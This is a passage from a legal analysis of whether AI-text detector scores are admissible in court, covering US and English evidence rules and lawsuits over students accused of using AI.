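Testing is the easiest factor for a proponent to satisfy. Anyone can run a detector on texts of known origin, and independent researchers have done so with Pangram and GPTZero. The support for Turnitin is weaker because its main figure comes from the company and the published outside tests are small. The test also has to match the version that scored the disputed text, so a 2025 audit is weak support if the developer has since retrained the detector.

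Researchers have published the workings of Binoculars and DetectGPT in full, so a critic can rebuild them and look for flaws. Companies publish papers on their detectors' training and performance but usually keep the trained models private. For both GPTZero and Pangram, the company's own employees wrote the main technical descriptions, so a proponent should present the outside audits first.

The error rate probably matters most, and it has to be measured on texts like the disputed one. GPTZero's strictest label wrongly flagged at most 3 in 1,000 of the pre-ChatGPT admissions essays, which is good evidence in a dispute over a short personal essay but poor evidence if the text is a 40-page appeal brief. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), experts had relied partly on studies of mice to explain a man's lung cancer. The Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an expert's opinion when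 there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data.

A proponent could close much of that gap cheaply, because court filings are public. An expert could run the detector on 300 briefs of the same kind, each by a different lawyer and filed before ChatGPT came out. If it flagged none, its actual false positive rate on such briefs would probably be below 1 per cent. The expert would also need to generate briefs with AI to see how many the detector catches. The developer may have trained the detector on the same public filings, though, so unpublished documents from a law firm's archive would make a better test.

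Detectors are weakest on standards for their use. DNA laboratories follow published guidelines and undergo outside inspection, but a paralegal can run GPTZero with no training. The user decides whether to leave in headings and footnotes, and which label counts as a flag. Such choices changed some labels even on Isley and colleagues' short essays, and a brief full of quoted statutes gives the user more of them to make. Writing down a procedure before anyone scores the disputed text would answer part of this objection.

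General acceptance depends on what the expert claims to detect. Many universities pay for detectors and others have dropped them, but courts look for acceptance among the relevant scientists, not among customers. Published tests are fairly consistent in showing that the leading products recognise unedited chatbot text. Results vary widely for text that someone has rewritten, so an expert who claims to detect it will have more trouble showing general acceptance.

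A federal judge could reasonably admit a Pangram or GPTZero result on an ordinary essay if a qualified expert presented it, but exclude a result on a legal brief if nobody had validated the detector on briefs. Rule 403 allows a judge to exclude even reliable evidence if the risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. Jurors could easily take "98% AI" to mean a 98 per cent chance that the person cheated.

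### The English rules on experts

English civil courts control expert evidence mainly by requiring permission for it. Under Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules, the court restricts expert evidence to what it reasonably needs to resolve the case, and it can order both sides to share an expert. The expert's duty to help the court overrides any duty to whoever is paying. If specialists disagree, the report must summarise the range of opinion, so an expert who trusts AI detectors must also describe the objections to them.

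In *Kennedy v Cordia* (2016), a Scottish personal injury case, the UK Supreme Court held that expert evidence must assist the court to be admissible, and that the witness must have the necessary knowledge, be impartial and draw on a reliable body of knowledge or experience. A tutor who knows only how to upload essays to Turnitin would struggle to qualify as an expert. In criminal trials, judges also follow a practice direction that, much like *Daubert*, asks them to consider the quality of the data, the validity of the method and whether the expert has allowed for uncertainty.

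An expert who presents a detector's result as a likelihood ratio will have to deal with *R v T* (2010). A footwear examiner in a murder case had used likelihood ratios to assess how well a pair of trainers matched marks at the scene. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction, partly because the figures on how common such shoes were were not a firm enough basis for the calculation. Many statisticians criticised the judgment, because an expert who avoids numbers still has to judge how rare a match is. Although this was a criminal case, the court's concern about data applies to detectors too. A ratio based on hundreds of comparable essays should fare better than the guessed figures for a style shift or a clean version history.

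English courts have traditionally presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence otherwise. The Post Office benefited from this presumption when it prosecuted sub-postmasters using figures from Horizon, its faulty accounting system. The presumption should not help someone relying on an AI detector much, because even a detector that works properly flags some human-written essays as AI-generated.

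English courts may come to rely more on disclosure than on detection when experts use AI in their own reports. A UK judge has instructed expert witnesses to be transparent about their use of AI (So, 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*). The instruction follows a recommendation by the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body whose report also covers witness statements and people without lawyers (Carolino, 2026, *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*). An expert who hides AI use after such an instruction has broken a clear rule, but the other side still has to prove the use.

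### Proposed Rule 707: a score without an expert

Suppose the client in an American case testifies, "I put the article into GPTZero and it came back 98 per cent AI." The client is not an expert, so Rule 702 does not clearly apply. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty, according to an abstract reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026). Bellin's title suggests that his solution is the hearsay rule, which restricts second-hand statements. Furman's committee thinks the hearsay rule probably does not apply, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program.

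The committee's own proposal was Rule 707. The version published in August 2025 would apply Rule 702's four requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert. The public could comment until 16 February 2026, according to the National Law Review, and the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) records more than 70 written comments.

Most commentators thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. A few said there was no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) includes another objection, that judges would have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that suit algorithms.

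The committee rewrote the rule in May 2026. The new draft covers only the output of artificial intelligence, a term it defines broadly enough to include AI detectors. A party offering that output would have to give the other side reasonable notice and ordinarily have an expert explain how the system reliably produced the result. A court could accept other proof only in "exceptional circumstances".

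A printed detector score would almost certainly fail that test. The draft's explanatory note says that other proof might include convincing validation tests and objective studies showing a low error rate, but a printout contains neither. The note also lists questions for the judge:

- Does the training data represent the population in the case?
- Has anyone validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances?
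- What records does the system keep, and can someone reproduce or audit the result?
- Have independent bodies evaluated it, and can they and the opponent get access to it?
- Does the opponent know enough about how and why it works?

A proponent could attach the admissions-essay study and ask for the exception, which might work if the disputed essay is similar to those in the study. Access would be a problem with Turnitin's detector, which the company refused to let Businessweek test. No one can fully explain, either, why a trained classifier gave an essay a particular score. Under the note, a court should in most cases find an unexplainable process unreliable, but an expert may overcome this by showing how developers trained the system and that it rarely makes mistakes.

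Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. In May 2026 the committee decided not to seek a second round of comments and to consult technology experts first. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put any version more than three years from taking effect. An October symposium was to consider whether the rule is needed at all, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* says officials are "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project. Bellin's abstract says the federal proposal did not survive public comment. That is true of the 2025 wording, but the committee kept its revised draft for further study. In Canada, Ontario is also drafting civil rules on AI-generated evidence, with the text expected in November 2026, according to Wilbur's *Ontario to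 formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026).

A companion draft, Rule 901(c), deals with fabricated evidence and could affect an accused person's own records. Suppose a freelancer offers early drafts to prove that no chatbot wrote the article, and the client says a chatbot produced those too. Under the draft rule, the client would first need enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the early drafts were fabricated. The freelancer would then have to show that they were more likely than not authentic. According to *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026), facts that might support the client's challenge include inconsistent timestamps, missing metadata and a missing original file. The committee has not approved this draft rule either.

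### What courts have ruled so far

The best-known rulings on AI-written filings and expert reports do not decide whether a detector's score is admissible. In *Ayinde*, *Fletcher* and *Kohls*, the judges had evidence of false citations, together with unconvincing explanations or an admission. In a patent case involving the retailer Overstock, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) used the lawyers' statements to determine who had drafted each disputed filing.

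This does not show that courts reject detector scores. A judge who already has a false quotation and a lawyer's evasive answers does not need a score, and a party may decide against offering one because an expert would cost too much. Scores do appear in students' lawsuits. GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026) lists *Rignol v. Yale*, a pending case brought by a business student whom Yale suspended after GPTZero flagged an exam. But Rignol is suing for discrimination and breach of contract, so the court could decide the case without ruling on whether GPTZero is reliable enough to use at trial.

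Rulings on experts who used chatbots are a closer guide. In *Ferlito*, a product liability case about an axe, an expert finished his report and then asked ChatGPT about the best way to secure the axe's head to its handle. The judge admitted his evidence because he had used ChatGPT only to "confirm what he had already opined", according to Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Expert's Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design*. An expert who examined the drafts and sources and reached a view before running Pangram could make the same argument, but it fails if the expert would have had no opinion without the score.

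An expert on AI detection also has to be careful about using AI in their own report. In *Kohls*, the court refused to let the state file a corrected declaration. It said it could not accept false statements, "innocent or not", in an expert's sworn evidence (quoted in Drug and Device Law Blog, *Who Is the Expert When Expert Witnesses Use AI*, 2026).

### What persuaded courts to accept DNA software

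Courts have already decided whether to trust probabilistic genotyping software, another kind of program that most judges cannot check for themselves. It analyses samples that contain several people's DNA and gives a likelihood ratio for whether the suspect contributed.

In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), police had found a pistol with DNA from three people on it. A program called STRmix attributed about 7 per cent of the DNA to one of them, and gave a ratio of 49 million to 1 in favour of that person being Daniel Gissantaner. The trial judge excluded the result, but the Sixth Circuit reversed. It applied the *Daubert* factors and found that scientists had tested STRmix on mixtures of known origin and published more than 50 peer-reviewed articles about it. In one study, it had correctly excluded people who were not in the mixture 99.1 per cent of the time. Published guidelines governed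 its use, and dozens of laboratories, including the FBI's, had adopted it. The court left most remaining doubts about how the local laboratory had used it for the jury to weigh.

A 99.1 per cent success rate means that about 9 in 1,000 innocent people get a result that points towards them. The best detectors have done better than that on human essays, so their raw error rates are not the main obstacle to admission. But DNA software has been studied much more, and laboratories check it on their own equipment before using it. The ratio it produces also shows how strong each match is, whereas a detector's percentage may not. Finally, AI writing, unlike human DNA, can change when a company releases a new model, so a detector's earlier test results may no longer apply.

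Courts have differed on whether DNA companies must reveal their source code. In *United States v. Anderson* (2023), a federal judge in Pennsylvania admitted results from TrueAllele, a rival program with secret code, relying largely on its validation studies. New York's highest court had accepted the same program under *Frye* a year earlier, in *People v. Wakefield*. But in *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered that the defence be allowed to examine TrueAllele's code, under a confidentiality order, before the trial judge decided whether to admit the results.

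Inspecting a program's code can reveal problems. After a federal judge gave the defence access to the code of New York City's own DNA program in 2016, a defence expert found that it dropped some data from its calculations with no warning to the user. A detector's code is less informative, because its behaviour depends mostly on millions of trained numerical values that nobody can read like instructions. An opponent would usually learn more from running hundreds of texts through the same version of the detector.

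### Linguists who could describe but not conclude

A court can admit part of a comparison of texts and exclude the rest, as a New Jersey federal court did in *United States v. Van Wyk* (2000). An FBI agent, James Fitzgerald, had compared threatening letters with writing known to be the defendant's. The court let him point out similarities, but not say who had written the letters. The method had no known error rate and no accepted standards, and the jury could look at the similarities and draw its own conclusion.

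Fitzgerald had also worked on the Unabomber case, in which the FBI used a comparison of writings to get a warrant to search Ted Kaczynski's cabin. A search warrant requires only probable cause, and the rules of evidence do not apply. Kaczynski later pleaded guilty, so no jury had to assess the comparison. Evidence can justify starting an investigation even if it is not good enough for an expert to name the author at trial.

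The *Van Wyk* approach suits many of the signs that a chatbot wrote something. A witness could show the jury a code such as "turn0search0" in the middle of a sentence, explain where such codes come from, and list the quotations that do not appear in their sources. The jury could then decide whether a chatbot wrote the text. This would not work for a detector, because its score is already an answer to that question. Without the score, the witness could only describe which sentences the program highlighted, and jurors could not see why it highlighted them.

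### What to bring and what to ask

The proponent should prepare the following before the hearing, and the opponent should request it well in advance.

| Subject | What the proponent should bring | What the opponent should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The product's name, version and settings, and the date of the test | Did the published studies test this version? |
| Threshold | The cut-off or label that counts as a flag, chosen beforehand | Would a stricter setting have cleared the text? |
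| Similar texts | Error rates for the same genre, length and type of writer | How many human texts were in the test, and who chose them? |
| Repeat runs | Every result, including any that came out "human" | Does the result change without the headings, quotations or footnotes? |
| Raw output | The full report and the exact file submitted | What does the percentage measure, and did the program adjust it? |
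| The witness | Someone who can explain the method and its mistakes | Would you hold this opinion without the score? |

If the proponent has only a screenshot of the detector's result, the opponent should first object to its admission and then argue about its weight. If the judge admits it, the opponent's best reply may be to run the same version of the detector on work that the accused wrote under supervision and on comparable documents from before ChatGPT. The opponent should be ready to disclose all the results, because a few hand-picked false positives would be open to the same criticism as a single hand-picked flag.

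## How student cases have been decided

Students rarely get to argue about rules of evidence, because courts usually review only the university's decision. The kind of hearing the university must give them first depends partly on who runs the university.

### What the law requires of a hearing

Public schools and universities in the United States are part of the state, so the Constitution requires due process before they take away something it protects, such as a place at school. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), a case about suspensions of up to ten days, the Supreme Court required only that the school tell students what they are accused of and why, and let them give their side. Heavier penalties call for more. The Congressional Research Service's *Due Process and Public University Disciplinary Procedures* lists three factors that courts weigh:

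- how much the person stands to lose;
- how likely a mistake is, and how much extra safeguards would help;
- the government's own interest.

A student facing expulsion can therefore expect a more formal hearing than one facing a detention.

Because the due process clause does not bind private universities, New York courts ask whether a private university substantially followed its own rules and had a rational basis for its decision. A promise in the student handbook can therefore decide the case. If the handbook lets students bring an adviser, a university that doesn't allow one may lose in court, even if the Constitution would not have required one.

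### *Newby v. Adelphi*: a finding annulled

Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, handed in a history essay in November 2024 after getting help from a tutor in the university's support programme. Turnitin scored the essay 100% AI, and Professor Micah Oelze gave it zero and reported Newby to Michael Lacombe, the university's academic integrity officer.

Oelze reported that Newby denied using AI to fabricate the essay but admitted using Grammarly. In his court petition, Newby said he had denied using Grammarly to write it. Both accounts could be true, since Grammarly can correct sentences or write them. Newby also sent Lacombe results from two other detectors his parents had used, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT, which gave the essay a 0% chance of being AI-written.

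Lacombe notified Newby that he had been found responsible and had to attend a plagiarism workshop. The next day, Oelze wrote to Newby that he had expected Lacombe's team to make its own decision, but the system seemed to treat a student as responsible "unless you contest the claim again". He suggested that Newby reply that he disagreed. Newby appealed, and Lacombe rejected the appeal two days later, saying that a group of faculty had found Oelze's evidence good enough.

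Marber (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, annulled the finding for four reasons:

- Oelze's email undermined the accusation, which left the finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason".
- Adelphi's code of conduct promised students an adviser of their choice, and Newby had not had one. Adelphi argued that only its separate academic integrity code applied, but the judge held that both did.
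- Lacombe had not considered the two contrary detector results, although the code required a decision on the preponderance of the relevant information.
- Lacombe had both issued the finding and decided the appeal, so the right to appeal meant little.

She ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record and cancel the penalty. She denied every request she had not specifically addressed, which would include his claim for tuition and fees.

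The first reason is the least convincing. Oelze was mainly complaining about the process and did not write that he had been wrong. He suggested that Newby tell Lacombe that AI had not written the essay. But the other three faults would probably have been enough, because New York courts can annul a decision if a university did not substantially follow its own rules.

The judge held that Lacombe should have considered the parents' two results, but not that the results were right. She also did not decide whether Turnitin is reliable or whether AI wrote the essay. The parents' results may have been weak evidence, and Adelphi could have said so in its reasons and still found against Newby.

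*Newby* is a New York state ruling, though some reports wrongly call it federal. The Supreme Court in Nassau County, a trial court despite its name, decided it in an Article 78 proceeding. LCW's *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record for Student* (2026) describes this as a special New York procedure for reviewing whether an institution acted arbitrarily or broke its own rules. Other judges do not have to follow the ruling, and it depends heavily on Adelphi's own handbook.

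### *Yang v. University of Minnesota*: an expulsion upheld

Haishan Yang was a third-year doctoral student in health economics when he took an eight-hour qualifying exam in August 2024. He wrote it remotely from Morocco, according to Gizmodo's *Minnesota Grad Student Expelled for Allegedly Using AI Is Suing School*. The instructions allowed class materials but banned AI tools.

The four graders became suspicious because one answer used an acronym that did not appear in the preparatory reading, and the writing did not seem to match Yang's earlier work. They gave the questions to ChatGPT and compared its answers with his. LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University’s Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025) reports that they found near-identical examples and phrasing, and several exact matches. One grader, Peter Huckfeldt, wrote that the similarities seemed "extremely unlikely to be coincidental",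 according to the Minnesota Daily, a student newspaper.

Yang said that another grader, Hannah Neprash, had altered the ChatGPT answer by removing a summary paragraph and a header and changing bold text to plain. She had also shared it as a PDF instead of a link. A later court filing called the changes to the bold text and summary "trivial differences, even if intentionally made". They would matter if Yang's answer had no summary or bold text, because they would have made the two answers look more alike.

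A larger weakness of the comparison is that no published account of the case mentions checking how closely honest students' answers resembled ChatGPT's. Exact matches of long, unusual phrases would still be hard to explain innocently, but matches of standard terms would mean very little.

Yang answered the charge with a 35-page defence and chose a formal hearing before five faculty members and students. A student advocate, Roxanne Krietzman, told them that the suspect question was worth only 6.6 per cent of the exam, and that an AI detector had scored that section at 89 per cent but other questions below 30. When Yang's side tried to generate new ChatGPT answers during the hearing, the chair stopped them because the committee "does not create new evidence" at hearings. An accused student who wants to use such answers as evidence should therefore generate and save them beforehand.

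Yang's academic adviser, Bryan Dowd, supported him. According to TechStory, Dowd called the evidence "inconclusive" and told the panel he was bewildered by the "level of animosity directed at a student". The panel, which did not include Dowd, unanimously found that Yang had more likely than not used AI.

Minding the Campus' *UMN Expels Student for AI Use, Yet Faculty Practices Go Unchecked* (2025), an opinion piece, says that the hearing "relied heavily on GPTZero". Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, reports the opposite: the panel did not rely on AI-detection evidence. The panel did have an AI-probability score, which it admitted over Yang's objection, but it gave other reasons for its finding:

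- It trusted the graders' ability to recognise AI writing.
- Yang had used irrelevant sources and left out citations.
- He had made repeated excuses, and his testimony was inconsistent.

Yang also objected that the panel had heard about an earlier allegation, which the university had dismissed. It was apparently about homework that still contained an instruction to rewrite the text, for which he had received a warning. An instruction like that is strong evidence that AI was used on the homework, but much weaker evidence that he used it on a later exam.

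The Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion on 2 February 2026, holding that substantial evidence supported the finding. Yang complained about interruptions, time limits, restricted cross-examination and the university's failure to supply a link to some of the AI evidence until the end of the hearing. The court answered that he had known about the evidence and the charges for months and had received a full hearing.

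The court did not itself decide whether Yang used AI, or test whether the graders could recognise AI writing. The graders had the advantage of knowing the subject and Yang's earlier work, but nobody had measured how often such graders are wrong, and a detector with no known error rate would have attracted more criticism.

#### The federal case

Yang also sued Neprash and three other university officials in federal court, asking for more than $4 million and his place back. The court refused emergency relief in February 2025. A week later, Bryan (2025) struck out a nearly identical request in *Yang v. Neprash* because Yang, who was representing himself, had not filed the required papers.

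The court dismissed Yang's case on 31 October 2025. Yang claimed that the decision was arbitrary, violating substantive due process. In an academic case, a decision is arbitrary if officials acted in bad faith or departed substantially from academic norms, and the court found that they had done neither. He also claimed that the hearing was unfair, violating procedural due process. The court found that he had received detailed notice, an advocate, a chance to present evidence and an appeal. It also found this claim premature because he had not yet used every remedy available under Minnesota law.

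Sources differ on whether the expelled student could sue again. LCW says that the court dismissed the case without prejudice, which would allow him to refile, but Mealey's *Due Process Claim Dismissed In Expelled Student's AI Cheating Case* (2025) says that it dismissed the substantive claim with prejudice, which would bar him from refiling that claim. The court probably dismissed only the substantive claim with prejudice and left the procedural one open. Even so, the state court's later ruling that the procedure was fair would make the procedural claim hard to revive.

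Yang had other cases, including a defamation suit against Neprash and a suit over access to university data. Brown reported in February 2026 that some of Yang's lawsuits were still open.

### *Harris v. Adams*: a flag followed by an admission

In 2023 a student at Hingham High School in Massachusetts, whom the court calls RNH, worked with a partner on a documentary script about the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar. His history teacher, Susan Petrie, said she had let students use AI to find a topic but not to write the script. After Turnitin flagged parts of the script as AI-generated, she looked for further evidence.

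*Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Levenson, 2024) describes the evidence that a student, RNH, had used AI for a script. The version history showed large pastes and about 52 minutes spent in the document, compared with seven to nine hours for other students. Two other tools indicated AI use, although one of them, Draftback, only replays edits. The script cited two nonexistent books, *Hoop Dreams: A Century of Basketball* by "Robert Lee" and another by "Jane Doe", and did not mention AI.

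The invented books were more direct evidence of chatbot use than the 52 minutes, since RNH or his partner could have drafted the text elsewhere. That explanation is less persuasive, though, because RNH's English teacher had told students to write in the assigned Google document and not paste in text from another one.

RNH then told Andrew Hoey, the head of social studies, that he had used Grammarly to generate ideas and portions of the script. In a later meeting he described the request he had typed into it. The school gave him zero on two of the project's six parts and a Saturday detention, but let him start again on a new topic. He finished the year with a C-plus in history. The school's honour society rejected him at first and admitted him the following October.

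His parents sued and asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues. They wanted the court to raise his grade to a B and remove the detention from his record before he applied to universities. To get the order, they had to show they were likely to win the case. Levenson, a federal magistrate judge, denied the request in November 2024.

On procedure, he found that the school had met or exceeded the *Goss* standard, because staff had shown RNH the results and heard his explanation. He quoted an earlier ruling that due process "does not guarantee satisfactory, or even correct, outcomes". On the punishment itself, the parents would have had to show official conduct that "shocks the conscience", and he found no wrongdoing at all. He also rejected their more specific arguments:

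- **The handbook did not mention AI.** It did forbid unauthorised use of technology, and schools can punish dishonesty without a rule describing every form of it.
- **An AI is not an author, so copying from it is not plagiarism.** Levenson replied that a student could not pass off *Beowulf* or Homer as their own work either, however uncertain the authorship.
- **RNH was confused about the rules.** Months after the project, he had described the English lesson on AI as "an academic honesty point".
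- **The school interviewed him without his parents.** The law did not require it to wait for them, and nobody offered evidence that staff had forced a confession.

The parents' lawyer questioned the accuracy of the detection tools at the hearing. Levenson responded in a footnote that nobody disputed RNH's use of AI. He therefore had no reason to assess Turnitin. Even if its flag had been correct only by chance, the admission and the invented books would still have been evidence of AI use.

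The ruling was preliminary, and Levenson described his findings of fact as preliminary too. The family's lawyer said the case would continue, according to Hingham Anchor's *Judge denies motion for preliminary injunction in AI case involving Hingham student*. No later ruling on the merits appears to have been reported, and GradPilot, a company that checks student essays, says in its 2026 tracker that it has not confirmed a final result. The tracker lists "teacher judgment" as the detector, but the court order shows that the investigation began with Turnitin.

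### Suits against Yale, Michigan and Palo Alto

In three newer American lawsuits, a student or parent argues that the method used to detect AI discriminates against a particular group.

Thierry Rignol, a French student on Yale's executive business programme, sued in February 2025 after GPTZero flagged his final exam. According to Crowell & Moring's *Ivy League Lawsuit Centers on Alleged Impermissible Use of AI in Academia* (2025), he claims that Yale pressured him to confess, gave him a failing grade and suspended him without a proper chance to defend himself. He also claims that it discriminated against him as a non-native English speaker and retaliated when he complained. To show that GPTZero is unreliable, he ran the writing of Yale's president through it. This shows at most that the detector can be wrong, and doesn't measure how often it wrongly flags exams by French speakers. The court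 refused a preliminary injunction in May 2025, and GradPilot lists the case as pending.

A University of Michigan student sued in February 2026 after the university put her on disciplinary probation and assigned her a 1,000-word reflective essay for using AI on course papers. She has an anxiety disorder and obsessive-compulsive disorder, and says that staff could mistake writing traits related to her disabilities for signs of AI. GradPilot reports that no commercial detector was involved. According to her complaint, the instructor gave the student's outline to an AI and treated the resemblance between its text and hers as proof. If so, the test was badly flawed, because an essay and a chatbot's answer based on the same outline will share its structure whoever wrote the essay.

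The court denied her a preliminary injunction in May 2026, and a motion to dismiss the case was pending when GradPilot last updated its entry. Reason reports that on 28 July the judge also refused to let her sue under a pseudonym, ruling that fear of damage to her reputation and her future as a doctor was not enough. Students who sue may therefore have their names made public along with the accusation.

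In Palo Alto, California, Takashi Kato sued the school district in May 2026 over his son's essay on *The Crucible*, which Turnitin had scored at 76 per cent. According to GradPilot, he claims sex and race discrimination and says that teachers' checks flagged boys in the class far more often than girls. That difference would not prove the software is biased, because the boys may have used AI more. To test for bias, he would need to compare how often the software flags boys' and girls' essays known to be human-written. The case was newly filed when GradPilot listed it.

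### Rulings outside the United States

Dubai's Court of Cassation, the highest court there to have heard such a case, ruled against a master's student in international dispute resolution law on 29 October 2026. Ali reports in *Dubai court upholds student's dismissal over AI-generated thesis misconduct* that an investigator from Birmingham Law School had concluded that the student used AI to generate parts of his thesis and copied material without proper acknowledgement. The university dismissed him, and he asked the courts to reinstate him and award Dh100,000 in compensation.

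An appeal court appointed an expert, who found that the thesis contained invented or inaccurate legal references and cited rulings that did not exist or that it misrepresented. The student objected that detection software is unreliable and that the expert should not have examined the content of the thesis. The Court of Cassation held that doubts about the software did not undermine the other evidence, so it did not have to decide how reliable the software was. It also held that checking the references was a proper way to test the work's integrity. It found the university's decision lawful and refused compensation.

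The Dubai expert could re-examine the thesis, which neither the New York nor the Minnesota court did. This gave the student an independent check on the university's evidence, but it also produced more evidence against him.

In November 2023, the Administrative Court in Munich, Germany, refused to order the city's technical university to provisionally admit a master's applicant suspected of using AI to write his essay. Software had rated the essay 45 per cent AI, and professors found it far more polished than other applicants' essays and the one he had submitted the year before. The court accepted this as prima facie proof of AI use. Under that German doctrine, a court may infer the usual cause from a typical set of facts unless the other side shows a serious possibility of a different cause, which the applicant did not do.

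This approach makes hidden AI use easier to prove because the student has to explain the improvement. It is reasonable only if AI is the usual cause of such improvements.

The Dutch rulings described earlier concerned bibliographies, but an Indian case concerned a detector score. Kaustubh Shakkarwar, a master's student at Jindal Global Law School, went to the Punjab and Haryana High Court in 2024 after the school failed him over exam answers that it said were 88 per cent AI-generated. The school then passed him, and the court closed the case without deciding whether that figure was right. People nevertheless cite the case as a victory over a detector.

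### Complaints in England and Wales

The OIA, the student complaints body, decides whether a university followed its procedures and reached a reasonable decision, but does not usually decide whether the student used AI. Its July 2025 summaries cover six complaints involving AI. Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* (2025) describes several of them.

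| Complaint | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| An autistic student said the detector was biased against their style | Upheld | The university had not properly considered the student's planning and preparation |
| A student used Grammarly and thought it was allowed | Upheld | No fair chance to respond, and too much weight on a late viva |
| A student said they had only looked up synonyms on Google | Partly upheld | The university had not considered whether Turnitin was less reliable for non-native speakers |
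| A postgraduate blamed poor record-keeping for invented references | University agreed to reconsider | The university had not given detailed reasons |
| A student admitted AI use in a viva and wanted credit for honesty | Rejected | The student had not declared the use |
| An MBA student said AI had written their feedback | Rejected | The marker's account deserved more weight than a detector result |

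The software had previously flagged another of the autistic student's essays, and the university had later accepted that the student had not used AI. When the university reconsidered the second case, it again found no misconduct. The earlier mistake was relevant because it suggested that the detector might flag this student's writing unusually often.

In the third case, the OIA accepted a separate finding that the student had colluded with someone else. A university can therefore make a serious mistake about AI and still have a sound case on another charge.

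In the MBA complaint, the student relied on the detector and the university called it unreliable, a reversal of their usual roles. The OIA agreed with the university. Universities that defend their own staff's work this way will find it difficult to treat a detector score alone as proof against a student.

In its accompanying guidance, the OIA tells universities to consider a range of evidence and to understand what detection software can and cannot do. It also tells them to ask whether disability, a communication difference or a first language other than English could have affected either the student's understanding of the rules on AI or how the work looked to the university.

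### Do these cases turn on procedure and corroboration?

GradPilot says that every American decision so far has turned on process, not on detection technology. The table compares the main rulings.

| Ruling | Evidence besides a detector score | What the court asked | Result | Left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Newby*, New York, 2026 | Disputed remark about Grammarly | Did Adelphi follow its rules and have a rational basis? | Student won | Turnitin's reliability; who wrote the essay |
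| *Yang*, Minnesota appeal, 2026 | Graders' opinions, chatbot comparison, odd sources, inconsistent testimony | Did substantial evidence support the finding? | University won | How accurate the graders were |
| *Yang*, federal court, 2025 | Same | Was the decision arbitrary or the process unfair? | University won | Possibly the procedural claim |
| *Harris*, Massachusetts, 2024 | Admission, large pastes, invented books | Were the parents likely to win? | School won at this stage | Final outcome; detector accuracy |
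| Munich, 2023 | Professors' comparison with other essays | Was there prima facie proof? | University won at this stage | Final outcome |
| Dubai, 2026 | Invented rulings and false references | Was the dismissal lawful? | University won | Detector reliability |

In every ruling here that went against a student, the university or school had evidence besides a detector score. The student won in *Newby*, where there was almost no other evidence. The six rulings support the need for corroboration, but they are too few to establish a rule, and two of them come from the same dispute.

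Corroborating evidence also varies greatly in strength. A student's admission that includes the request they typed into Grammarly is very strong evidence. A grader's confidence that an answer sounds like ChatGPT may be no better than a detector score, and can be worse if nobody has tested the grader's accuracy. The Minnesota court accepted both the graders' opinions and the other evidence, so we can't tell whether the opinions alone would have been enough.

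The amount of procedure a school provides does not by itself decide who wins. Yang had an advocate and cross-examined witnesses but still lost, while RNH's school won after giving him only a few meetings. Adelphi lost partly on procedure, because it broke promises in its own code, and partly on evidence, because the judge thought the professor's email had undermined the accusation.

The reliability of detectors has mattered outside the courts. The OIA criticised a university for not asking whether Turnitin was less accurate for non-native speakers, so a complaint can succeed partly because of how detectors work. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against Workado for advertising its detector as 98 per cent accurate. According to GradPilot, the commission put the real figure at about 53 per cent and barred the unsupported claims. The order concerned one company's advertising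 and is not evidence of how accurate Turnitin or GPTZero is.

In most of these cases, courts were reviewing a school's decision rather than determining who wrote the work, so they had little reason to examine detectors. Many disputes also end before they reach a judge. After GPTZero flagged his work, William Quarterman, a student at the University of California, Davis, cleared his name in 2023 by producing his Google Docs edit history, and he never sued. If universities drop cases in which the student can disprove the detector's score, the cases that reach court will tend to have other evidence.

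In none of these rulings had a university followed all its hearing rules and found a student guilty on a detector score alone. A reviewing court might uphold such a finding if the university had tested the detector on similar essays and considered the student's drafts. If the panel had only a percentage and didn't know how often the detector was wrong, the court would have good reason to call the panel's decision irrational.
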